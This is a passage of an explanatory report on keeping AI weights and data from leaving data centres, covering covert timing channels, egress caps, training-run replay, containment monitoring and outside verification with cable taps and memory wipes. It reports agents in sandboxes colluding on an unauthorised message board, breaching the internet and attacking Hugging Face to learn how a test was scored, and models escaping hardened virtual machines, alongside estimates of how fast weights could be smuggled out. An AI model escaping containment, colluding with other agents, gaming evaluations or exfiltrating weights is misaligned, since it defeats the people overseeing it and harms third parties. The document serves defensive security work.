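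*Mirage* (2026) comes closer to a firm limit for services that reuse computations. It holds back the first token until about the 97th percentile of the time a response takes without reuse. Responses that reuse computations and about 97% of those that don't then start after the same delay. Lower-overhead versions that tried to imitate the normal spread of delays left differences that a listener could exploit. But the method doesn't change the gaps between later tokens, so it wouldn't stop a compromised server from using those gaps to leak data.

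### Release on a fixed schedule

A trusted gateway can remove the server's control over timing by holding the text and releasing it on a schedule that doesn't depend on when the text arrived. The schedule has to look fixed to the recipient as well as to eavesdroppers. Dummy packets can hide a gap from someone who sees only encrypted traffic, but the customer decrypts the stream and can see that no text came. The gateway must therefore hold enough text in reserve to never run out.

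The table compares possible rules for the running scenario. It assumes that each response has 1,000 tokens and each token takes 20 milliseconds to generate, so a whole response takes 20 seconds. For the two rules that stream text as it arrives, it again assumes two distinguishable delays per release. For the rules that release a response at the next whole second or ten-second mark, it assumes every response leaves within a minute.

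| Gateway's rule | Most that timing can carry per day | Wait for the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Stream every token | 62.5 GB | 0.02 seconds |
| Stream in batches of five | 12.5 GB | 0.1 seconds |
| Whole response, at the next second | 370 MB | About 20 seconds |
| Whole response, at the next ten-second mark | 160 MB | About 25 seconds |
| Steady stream, starting five seconds after the request | None, unless the text runs out | 5 seconds |
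| Whole response, exactly one minute after the request | None, unless it is late | 60 seconds |

The steady stream looks like the best compromise for a chatbot. The customer waits a few extra seconds at the start, whereas holding back the whole response would defeat the purpose of streaming. The gateway would have to release text slightly more slowly than the server normally produces it, and keep more text in reserve at busy times. If a server fell behind, the gateway could end that response with an error and log the failure. A server with unusually many failures would then attract attention.

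Predictive mitigation limits how much information such failures can reveal. As *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) describes it, the system uses past non-secret information to predict when each output will be ready, and holds early outputs until the predicted time. If an output is late, the system switches to a longer interval. Information leaks only at these switches, so the total leakage has a provable limit.

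For example, suppose each failure doubles the interval and the system allows at most 12 doublings over a million time slots. The pattern of failures can then convey at most $12 \times \log_2(1{,}000{,}001)$, or about 240 bits. That is negligible compared with the size of the weights, but almost enough to leak an encryption key. The method also slows harmless traffic, and *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* notes that the workload of a practical virtual machine is hard to predict.

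Fixed schedules slow a cluster down much less when nobody is waiting for each word. Lee and colleagues' system sends encrypted packets of equal size at equal intervals, using dummy data when there is nothing to send. In tests on two machines with one graphics chip each, network throughput fell by 17% to 39%. But most of the work happened on the chips rather than the network, so fine-tuning two Llama 3 models took only 2% to 4% longer. Generating text in large batches was 1.4% slower at the best batch size.

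The team considers the system less suitable for chatbots, whose prompts and responses vary unpredictably in length. The team also leaves physical attacks out of its threat model, so the system would complement the shielding in MIRI's design rather than replace it. With dummy data, the link always runs at its peak rate and carries far more than 1 TB a day, so the operator should enforce the egress cap before the trusted gateway adds the dummy data.

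### One-way links and RAND's secure data centre

When a file is sent over an ordinary network connection, the receiver sends back acknowledgements, and their timing and contents can carry information. A data diode is a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, for example with a light source at one end of a fibre and only a light detector at the other.

A data diode pointing into the cluster can deliver prompts and software without giving the cluster any way to reply over that link. One pointing out can deliver logs to a monitoring system while preventing anyone who breaks into that system from using the link to reach the cluster. In both cases the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived intact, so it has to add error-correcting data or send important messages more than once.

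An AI service needs at least one outgoing path for its responses, and a diode does not limit what those responses contain or when they leave. The diode's main benefit is that the operator has only that path to watch and can put the gateway, the cap and the release schedule there.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) designs a whole facility around this idea. The design is meant to protect trained models at SL5, against the most capable states. It divides the system into strictly separated partitions, with data diodes and formally verified message protocols between them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. To keep the proofs manageable, the components have only the features they need.

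A proof covers only what is in the specification. If the specification lists which messages may cross a boundary but not when, a verified protocol can still leak data through the timing of its messages. A verified component can also leak data through its power cable, so the facility still needs the physical tests described above.

RAND says that operators could build these facilities today with proven technologies, and recommends detailed design work and prototypes. Because the design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. A company that updates its models every few weeks and serves millions of customers could hardly accept those limits for its main service.

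*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, is less optimistic about a related idea, a sealed accelerator that can perform only the operations needed to run a model. It lists an interface with a known limit on leakage as a key research need. Such an interface would be patterned on the hardware security module, which uses cryptographic keys without releasing them and which researchers have studied for decades. Leading firms estimated that it would take 18 months to four years to make such a device resistant to physical attack by a state, including analysis of its power use and radio emissions.

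Both assessments can be right, because a guarded building with few connections can make up for weaknesses in the chips inside it, whereas a sealed accelerator would have to rely on its own protections.

### Bandwidth thresholds

Governments have long accepted that they can't remove every covert channel. The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1983 criteria for secure computers, classed a covert channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeded 100 bit/s, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. Channels below 1 bit/s were acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system also had to be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds.

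These thresholds refer to a channel's maximum rate, which is usually higher than a thief would achieve. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) points out that a noisy channel needs error-correcting codes and that sending a single bit may take considerable processing. Overestimating the rate is sensible when setting a security limit.

The table shows what each threshold means for different secrets, with the rate of 5 kbit/s from MIRI's example added.

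| Rate | 256-bit key | 100 KB document | Full weights | Weights shrunk 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bit/s | 43 minutes | 93 days | 2.5 million years | 160,000 years |
| 1 bit/s | 4 minutes | 9 days | 250,000 years | 16,000 years |
| 100 bit/s | 3 seconds | 2 hours | 2,500 years | 160 years |
| 5 kbit/s | 0.05 seconds | 3 minutes | 51 years | 3 years |

The old Orange Book bandwidth thresholds are far stricter than necessary for protecting weights, since a channel with 50 times the Orange Book's threshold for high bandwidth could still take decades to move them. But the thresholds are too loose for protecting keys, because a channel within the acceptable limit could carry one out in about four minutes.

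A better threshold depends on the secret being protected. If the operator wants to protect $M$ bits for a time $T$, and a thief could compress them by a factor of $k$, the combined rate of all the side channels must stay below $M/(kT)$. For the running scenario's weights, protected for five years with $k = 16$, the limit is about 3.2 kbit/s. For a 256-bit key that the operator replaces every day, it is only about one bit every five and a half minutes. Nobody is likely to verify a limit that low across a whole data centre, so the operator should keep valuable keys and documents off the machines that hold the weights and generate the responses.

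## Training clusters

Documents and weights can't be kept apart in a training cluster, because its machines need both at once. Otherwise, a training cluster seems easier to seal than one that serves the public, because no customers are waiting for replies and most of its output is useful only inside the cluster. For example, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring program rewards good results, can generate as much text as a chatbot service without any of it leaving.

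The data that leaves a training cluster is large and hard to predict. Nobody knows in advance what should be in an error report, a crashed chip's memory dump (which can exceed 100 GB) or a file that a researcher requests for an experiment, whereas a verifier with the random seed can work out what a chatbot's response should be. Sending a finished model to the servers that will run it moves the same data a thief would take, so only the destination and authorisation distinguish the transfer from a theft.

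### What a training run sends

Suppose the 1 TB model in the running scenario has 500 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. Training usually needs more precision, so a common setup stores a 4-byte value for each parameter. The optimiser, which adjusts the parameters, keeps two more 4-byte numbers for each. A checkpoint that can restart the run therefore takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 6 TB.

At each training step, the cluster computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter. For a model with 500 billion parameters, a gradient with one 2-byte number per parameter takes up 1 TB.

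The table assumes that a step takes 20 seconds, that the software records 10,000 metrics per step, and that 10,000 chips each report 100 readings every ten seconds. The last two columns show how quickly a thief could take the weights over a link just large enough for each flow.

| Flow | Size each time | Per day | Full weights | Weights shrunk 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, every step | 1 TB | 4,320 TB | 20 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
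| Checkpoints, every hour | 6 TB | 144 TB | 10 minutes | 38 seconds |
| Combined updates, every 500 steps | 1 TB | 8.6 TB | 2.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| Chip readings, every ten seconds | 4 MB | 35 GB | 29 days | 1.8 days |
| Training metrics, every step | 40 KB | 170 MB | 16 years | 1 year |

If the whole run is in one building, only the last two flows need to leave it. A trusted machine could also average the chip readings over groups of 100 chips, which would cut the total to about 520 MB a day. At that rate, the full weights would take over five years to leave, and shrunk weights about four months. A single-site training run can therefore work under a much tighter egress cap than a chatbot service. The finished model would also take too long to send out under the cap, so staff would have to carry it out on a drive.

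Research data could easily exceed such a cap. If a model has 16,384 activations per token in each layer, recording one layer for a million tokens produces 33 GB. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts research on a model's internals inside the weight enclave, so the recordings can stay there and only the results need to leave.

### Training across several sites

A developer may split a training run between sites because no single site has enough chips or electricity. Each site trains on different text, and the sites then combine their gradients to keep their copies of the model identical. In the example, each of two sites has to send the other 1 TB every 20 seconds, or 400 gigabits per second. Any bandwidth cap on that link must allow at least this rate, so someone could exfiltrate the weights through it in 20 seconds.

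The sites can instead train separately for 500 steps and then exchange the combined changes. That cuts the traffic 500-fold to 8.6 TB a day, which is still more than eight copies of the weights.

A thief wouldn't even need to add any traffic. If $w_0$ is the starting set of weights and $\Delta_t$ is the agreed change after exchange $t$, the weights after $N$ exchanges are

$$w_N = w_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{N} \Delta_t$$

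Anyone with the starting weights and the complete series of changes could add them together to get the finished model. A byte counter would register nothing unusual. Encryption protects the changes while they are on the cable, but not from an intruder who controls a machine at either end.

Thiergart and colleagues deal with this by requiring each weight enclave to sit in a single facility. A company can have several enclaves, but it can't connect them directly by network, so large transfers between them have to go on encrypted physical media. The wider SL5 network, which doesn't hold protected weights, can span several sites. Each connection between sites needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

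The main drawback of this rule is delay rather than limited capacity, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. If a courier took six hours, exchanging gradients after every 20-second step would make training about 1,000 times slower. The draft acknowledges that training across sites may be infeasible and suggests a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which couriers synchronise the sites once a day. With 20-second steps, each site would take 4,320 steps between exchanges, and the copies of the model might drift too far apart to combine well. If training across sites doesn't work, the developer has to find enough power and chips for its largest run in one place. Couriers also create a new target for theft, because a drive carrying a checkpoint holds the whole model, protected only by its encryption key.

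The draft leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand the most capable states, even with several encryptors. An operator with less ambitious security goals could reasonably use a dedicated encrypted link and treat the two sites as one cluster. The link leads only to another protected building, so a thief would still need to get the weights out of one of the buildings, and the operator can tightly cap how much data leaves through every other exit. But a break-in at either site would expose the weights at both.

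### Replaying parts of a training run

A verifier can recompute training as well as responses. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early scheme. The developer saves checkpoints and records cryptographic fingerprints of them and of the training data. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one and compares the result with the later one. Checking more pairs gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computation.

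*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers this approach for enforcing rules on large training runs. It points out that repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, and that hardware noise makes even identical runs gradually diverge. Checking short segments takes less compute, and restarting each check from a saved checkpoint gives rounding errors less time to build up.

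In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer must commit to its checkpoints before anyone knows which segments the verifier will choose. For each chosen segment, the verifier starts from the saved weights $w$, repeats the training and gets $\hat w$, while the trainer's record has $w'$. The error is

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat w - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat w - w \rVert}$$

The error for a segment is the distance between the two results, divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment. The verifier accepts the run if every error is below a tolerance. It sets the tolerance by replaying segments of its own honest run and adding a margin to the largest error. *OVIG* (2026) also replays intervals between committed checkpoints, and includes the optimiser's state in the checkpoints because training can't resume correctly without it.

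These checks require a lot of storage and compute for a large model. In the example, saving a checkpoint every hour of a 90-day run would take 13 petabytes of storage. A verifier with 1% of the cluster's chips would take about four days to replay one hour of training, so it would need the full 90 days to replay 22 one-hour segments, or 1% of the run. It would also have to divide the work among its chips differently, which would change how its results are rounded.

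*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes a way to avoid the tolerance. The trainer computes at a higher precision than the client requested, rounds each intermediate result and logs its rounding choices. The auditor follows the log wherever its own rounding would differ, so errors don't accumulate and the two sides can compare fingerprints of the weights. However, a compromised trainer might still influence the result through the choices it records. An operator would have to limit how far the auditor may follow the log, and keep the log inside the cluster.

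More fundamentally, none of these schemes can detect a copied checkpoint. Replaying a chatbot's responses can detect stolen data because the data has to replace tokens that the seed prescribes. But copying a checkpoint changes nothing in the training record, so every segment would still match. Proof-of-training-data schemes, which use such records to show what data a model learned from, have the same gap.

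Replay is more useful for a weights file that the operator intends to hand over, such as an openly released model or one fine-tuned for a customer. The recipient is entitled to those weights, but the file could also contain private documents or part of another model. A thief might tamper only with the end of the run, and a random sample of 22 segments would have only a 1% chance of including the last one. The verifier should therefore always replay the final segment and compare the result with the file that actually leaves.

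### How much a tolerance lets through

A file that passes this check could still hide a lot of data. Suppose a typical parameter is about 0.01 and changes by 0.001 during the final segment, and the verifier accepts errors of up to 1% of that change. The file's values can then differ from the verifier's by a root-mean-square amount of $\sigma = 10^{-5}$. Four-byte numbers near 0.01 are about $q = 10^{-9}$ apart, so each parameter has thousands of plausible values.

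Counting the possible files within the tolerance gives the maximum amount of hidden data. For $n$ parameters, when $\sigma$ is much larger than $q$, it is approximately

$$n \log_2\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi e}\,\frac{\sigma}{q}\right) \text{ bits}$$

In the example this comes to about 15 bits per parameter, or 960 GB in a 2 TB file. A file that passed the check could have room for almost an entire second model of the same size.

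Rounding the values to 2 bytes before release removes most of this room for hidden data. In the 2-byte format most common in training, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. But many parameters are so close to a rounding boundary that they could round up or down within the tolerance. That choice can still hide up to about 1 bit per parameter, or 60 GB, which is roughly the size of the 1 TB model after 16-fold compression.

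A trusted machine could further reduce the space for hidden data by adding random noise to the file before it leaves. The Shannon-Hartley limit is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$ bits per parameter, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the noise is ten times the tolerance, the SNR is 1/100 and the limit falls to 0.007 bits per parameter, or 450 MB for the whole file. Noise of that size affects a model about as much as storing its parameters at 8 bits, which many models tolerate. Adding it would be a good defence against hiding a second model, but 450 MB could still hold 4,500 documents of 100 KB.

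### Training jobs that run code

Reinforcement learning increasingly trains models as agents that write and run programs, and many evaluations test them on the same kind of work. The programs run in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what a job can reach. These programs often need software packages. OpenAI supplied them through a shared internal service that had its own internet access, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

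In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test used that service to contact each other and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Redwood Research and the independent evaluator METR found. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their most common motive was to learn how the test was scored. The agents had been using such message boards since May, when an OpenAI team noticed some of the activity, but the people who led the response to a related outage in July didn't know about it.

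The shared service was what Lampson called a storage channel. Even a perfect firewall on every sandbox could leave this route open if all the sandboxes can write to the same service. Read-only copies of the packages, with no internet connection, would provide the software without that route.

Thiergart and colleagues place experiments run by AI models in sandboxes on the wider SL5 network, outside the weight enclaves. They count a model that tries to copy out its own weights as an insider threat, but the first revision of their draft has no measures specifically for it. The separation should still help, because the model needs to send only commands from the enclave to its sandbox. Commands are text, so the operator can limit their volume and replay them, as with responses to a customer.

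### Containment tests and halt times

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July incident and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes broader monitoring, in which detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions for problems such as data theft. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

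Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, that these upgrades were not enough. On September 20, a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, reported that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. By November the company was training its frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes inside virtual machines on a network cut off from the internet, and says the company's models continually test this setup. These tests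 are better evidence than a design document, but OpenAI ran them itself, and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research didn't cover the safeguards.

The table shows how fast several organisations' defences have worked or should work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the alert times for the replay and the September incident, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* gives the shutdown time. The UK AI Security Institute case, which OpenAI disclosed in August, involved OpenAI models in an outside evaluation.

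| Case | Detection | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's recorded July activity, replayed through the new monitors | About 30 minutes after the escape, and over 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face | Not tested |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 28 | Unusual data transfers raised an alert | Contained within about an hour of detection |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Within 15 minutes | By hand, about 2.5 hours later |
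| OpenAI's current halt system | Depends on the monitors | Within 35 seconds of a decision |

The replay result is encouraging, but OpenAI knew about the July incident when it improved the monitors, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar attack. In September, detection worked and a person was reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff weren't sure whether it should have.

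OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system meant to fix this. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before generating more output. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) says research code changes too often to be a safe place for this check. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. If the system fails, it denies all requests. Jobs that involve agents also need an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued in September for requiring such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

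Stopping the model may not stop a program that it has already started, so the operator also needs to cut the job's network connections. Their bandwidth needs to be capped low enough that little data can leave before the cut. At 10 gigabits per second, the full weights in the running scenario could be transferred out in 13 minutes, and 44 GB in 35 seconds.

Deciding to halt a job usually takes much longer than halting it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and responders are expected to pause the job if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. To stop a thief from taking a copy of the weights in that hour, even one compressed 16-fold, the operator would have to cap the job's total outbound traffic at 17 MB per second.

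## Verification by an outside party

The operator controls every cap, monitor and halt system described so far, so they are little help to an outsider who distrusts the operator. A dishonest operator could raise the cap, falsify the log or run a verifier that passes everything.

| Outsider | What it wants to know | What it can't take on trust | What it can still rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whether its data stayed in the cluster | The operator's logs and gateway | The chip maker, a contract |
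| Regulator | Whether the operator's security claims are true | That the logs are complete | Fines, testimony from staff |
| Another state | Whether an undeclared model, or its results, left | Anything from the operator's country, including chips | Its own equipment, inspections, physics |

Verification is easiest for customers, because most of them are willing to trust the chip maker. As *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains, a data centre can already use attestation to show outsiders that its chips are genuine and up to date, and confidential computing to show what code is running on them. A regulator may not need special hardware either, since it can punish a company for lying. The regulator mainly has to stop the operator from choosing which records to show it.

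A rival state can't trust the chip maker, which may answer to the government under suspicion. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI, assumes that the operator's government and companies are all conspiring to cheat, and that the inspector's are all conspiring to steal the operator's secrets. Since the operator owns the weights, exfiltration here means a transfer that an agreement forbids, such as sending the results of an undeclared training run to another site.

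### Information barriers

To verify that nothing prohibited has left the cluster, an inspector has to examine its traffic and recompute some of its work. Recomputing the work requires a copy of the weights, and equipment that can read the weights could also leak them.

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem when they want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, because the radiation measurements that would prove it also reveal how the warhead works. Their solution is an information barrier, a device that examines secret material and releases only a few agreed bits. Cankaya describes two examples, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET analyses the measurements with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspectors only "go" or "no go". TRIS uses custom hardware built for a single comparison.

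A device that reports pass or fail once a day releases 3,650 bits in ten years. Leaking the running scenario's 1 TB of weights at that rate would take about 22 billion years. But 3,650 bits could hold 14 encryption keys of 256 bits each, so the operator also has to approve the program that decides what the device reports.

The budget is slightly larger because the device can also fail to answer. With three possible outcomes, each day's result can carry up to 1.58 bits, or about 5,800 bits in ten years. If the answer could arrive at any second of the day, its timing could add another 16 bits a day, or 60,000 in ten years. The device should therefore answer at a fixed time, and the two sides need to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

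An AI inspector's device has a much harder task than CIVET because it must run a large model. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any components. Recent proposals for AI therefore try to avoid any complex chip that both sides must trust.

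### Taps on the cables

Most of the ideas behind these proposals come from three earlier works. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, some on the chips, some outside them and some that depend on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting, in which a data centre registers what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose "digital perimeters" that commit the operator to a record of a cluster's traffic, according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

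In Cankaya's scheme, the inspector draws a perimeter around a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred, and puts a network tap on every cable that crosses it. The tap copies the traffic for checking. Its simplest part is a splitter, made by fusing the glass cores of two optical fibres so that the same light travels down both. The splitter has no electronics, so either side can check it under a microscope.

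Cankaya and colleagues design the gateway that processes the tapped traffic. It overwrites the parts of a message's header that the sender could choose freely, and releases messages on a fixed schedule. The new header values must be random, and neither side may pick them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. If the operator's number is 1011 and the inspector's is 0110, the gateway writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere, giving 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

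### Commitments to the traffic

The gateway then computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each group of messages and sends only the fingerprints to the inspector. A splitter gives the operator a copy of what the gateway sends, so the operator can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that nothing else went out. The operator keeps the traffic itself, and any record it altered later would no longer match the fingerprint.

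For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes. Disks to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token is sent separately with 200 bytes of formatting. On the same assumption, the running scenario would need 36.5 petabytes a year, or about €650,000 of disks.

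An inspector could use the fingerprints to discover customers' text by fingerprinting likely messages and looking for a match, even though nobody can run the fingerprint function backwards. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could make $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ guesses in a month. That is enough to find any sequence of three random tokens, or about seven tokens if only 1,000 are plausible at each position. They suggest that each message contain at least ten tokens.

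Ten messages per fingerprint looks like too few. In the compression tests described earlier, real responses compressed to about 1.4 bits per token. Ten tokens that continue a known text would therefore have roughly $2^{14}$, or 16,000, likely versions, and an inspector with a good language model could try them all. The paper's other suggestion, one fingerprint for every 100 messages, is much safer, because the inspector would have to guess about 140 bits. Exact timestamps inside the messages would also help if the inspector can't guess them.

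### Random challenges

The inspector now picks fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching records for an audit. As with the operator's own random audits, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Suppose the operator in the running scenario uses 0.1% of its traffic to send out the weights. The transfer takes 1,000 days, so three checks a day give a 95% chance of catching a false record before it ends. If the operator first shrinks the weights 16-fold, the transfer takes 62.5 days and the inspector needs 48 checks a day for the same chance.

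Such challenges are easy to run, which is an advantage over nuclear inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed on one number, how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

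The 95% figure assumes that the audit recognises every false record. A false record is easy to recognise if the operator can't produce it or it doesn't match its fingerprint. If the record matches but its text carries hidden data, the auditors have to recompute the response.

### A cluster that both sides trust

Scher and Thiergart discuss recomputing workloads in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, and call this "a tall order". Cankaya instead proposes three small clusters, one built by the operator's side, one by the inspector's side and one by a third party. All three sit inside the operator's building, each cut off from outside networks, so the secrets never leave the site. They receive the same records and repeat the same work, and a verdict leaves only if all three agree. The inspector's cluster can't pass off a stolen secret as a verdict, because the other two wouldn't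 produce the same output.

Each cluster pairs a simple trusted computer with ordinary AI chips that nobody has to trust. The computer gives the chips the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed output, so a compromised chip can't just repeat it. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace this arrangement. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take one chip about four weeks.

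The three clusters also have to get exactly the same results as the production servers. Cankaya argues that they can if the operator records the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work and how many requests it processed together. The evidence so far comes from an unoptimised emulator tested on a model with 4 billion parameters.

Without exact recomputation, a large cluster could leak a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues take the replay method's measured bound as 0.1 bits per token and apply it to 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. The total is 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out 1 TB of weights in under three days, or in three and a half hours if the weights are compressed 16-fold. Faked hardware failures could leak only about 1 kbit a day.

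A failed audit doesn't prove cheating, since a faulty chip can also cause a mismatch. If the parties treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they excuse every mismatch, the audits won't deter anyone. Cankaya wants them to agree in advance on a procedure that requires more disclosure at each stage until the cause is found. The design of that procedure is still an open question.

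### Sealing or destroying the equipment

By the end of an audit, the inspector's cluster has held weights and customers' data, so the operator can't let the cluster leave the building. The two sides can keep it sealed and under joint guard, and destroy parts that fail. But the inspector may want to take parts to a laboratory to look for tampering. The inspector can take optical parts because they store nothing, and Cankaya suggests making them easy to swap. The sides could randomly choose computers for laboratory testing before the equipment processes anything secret.

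Cankaya is much stricter about leaks from the audit room than from the production servers. A few kilobits per second from the servers might be tolerable, but even a few bits from the audit room could matter, because the inspector's own programmable devices process the operator's secrets there. The room may need only three racks, which makes strict guarding practical.

### Undeclared cables and hidden storage

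A tap copies only the traffic on its own cable, so it would miss data sent over a hidden one. An optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick, and a dishonest operator could hide one inside almost any solid object. MIRI's survey of side channels therefore relies on the guards and equipment checks described earlier. Unannounced inspections could also reveal a drive that isn't on the declared list. The survey leaves open whether destructive teardowns favour the inspector or whoever hides the hardware.

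None of this helps if the operator has another data centre that nobody knows about. Finding one is a job for intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

### Proofs of secure erasure

An inspector may also want proof that a machine no longer holds a copy of the weights. In a proof of secure erasure, the operator fills the machine's entire memory with numbers that the inspector specifies, and the inspector asks for the numbers at random locations. The numbers look random and don't compress, so a machine that can return them all has no room for anything else.

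Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, by a British hardware engineering firm, reports early tests. Sending enough numbers to fill a rack's 500 TB would take two to three hours over a typical link, so Amodo has the machine compute them from a short seed. The number at location $n$ is

$$L(n) = H(n \,\Vert\, L(p_1) \,\Vert\, \dots \,\Vert\, L(p_k))$$

where $H$ is a fingerprint function, $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are earlier locations and $\Vert$ means joining the values together. Each number depends on earlier ones, so a machine can't skip ahead.

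A cheater might still delete some numbers and recompute them when asked. To prevent this, the inspector sets a time limit, and the protocol keeps only numbers that take at least $\gamma$ steps to recompute. The method is secure if the machine cannot do $\gamma$ steps within the limit. The processor in Amodo's test could do 40.9 million steps a second, or 40,900 in the assumed limit of one millisecond, so Amodo set $\gamma$ to 65,536.

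On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the method wiped over 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached drive. From tests on larger machines, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or over 24 hours if its disks are included.

One millisecond is also long enough to fetch a number from a neighbouring machine, which takes one or two microseconds by Cankaya's figures. The inspector therefore has to wipe every machine at the same time, and an undeclared drive would undermine the proof.

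Some memory also can't be wiped because it holds the software that runs the wipe. Amodo hopes to reduce this memory to less than 1 GiB (about 1.07 GB) per tray. If each tray kept 1 GiB, 59 trays could together hold the running scenario's weights, shrunk 16-fold. Even 1 GiB is over two million times the 3,650 bits that a pass-or-fail device releases in ten years, so wiping the inspector's computers wouldn't make them safe to take home.

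### Prototypes and costs

Nobody has yet built the whole scheme and attacked it. Its parts are at very different stages:

| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gateway with fingerprints | A design, with a software simulation that ran at 39 Mbit/s against the 100 Gbit/s of a typical link |
| Taps with approximate replay | Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips |
| Memory wiping | Small demonstration, with estimates for large machines |
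| Three-cluster audit room | Proposal |
| Attestation, power readings and network limits | Test system planned on 16 Nvidia H100 chips |

The last row comes from Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. In this 18-month project, a government-funded research institute will attack the system with a test plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. Lucid says the result won't be good enough for a treaty. Lucid also reports Amodo's grades for the field, in which the security of the recomputation servers, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security are all "not on track".

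The equipment looks cheap. MIRI's physical defences would cost little compared with the racks they protect, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. Lost computing time could cost more than the equipment, because a 24-hour wipe once a month would take the cluster out of use for over 3% of the year.

On July 28, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Most of these tools would not be available for an agreement reached now. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that verification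 tools would let the data centres reopen. David isn't an expert, but the state of the prototypes supports that conclusion.

### Old data centres or new ones

Cankaya argues for retrofitting existing data centres mainly because it is faster. New AI chips take years to produce, and nobody can yet prove that a complex chip is free of sabotage. Taps, splitters and metal enclosures already exist, and Cankaya wants a system that can be installed within weeks or months.

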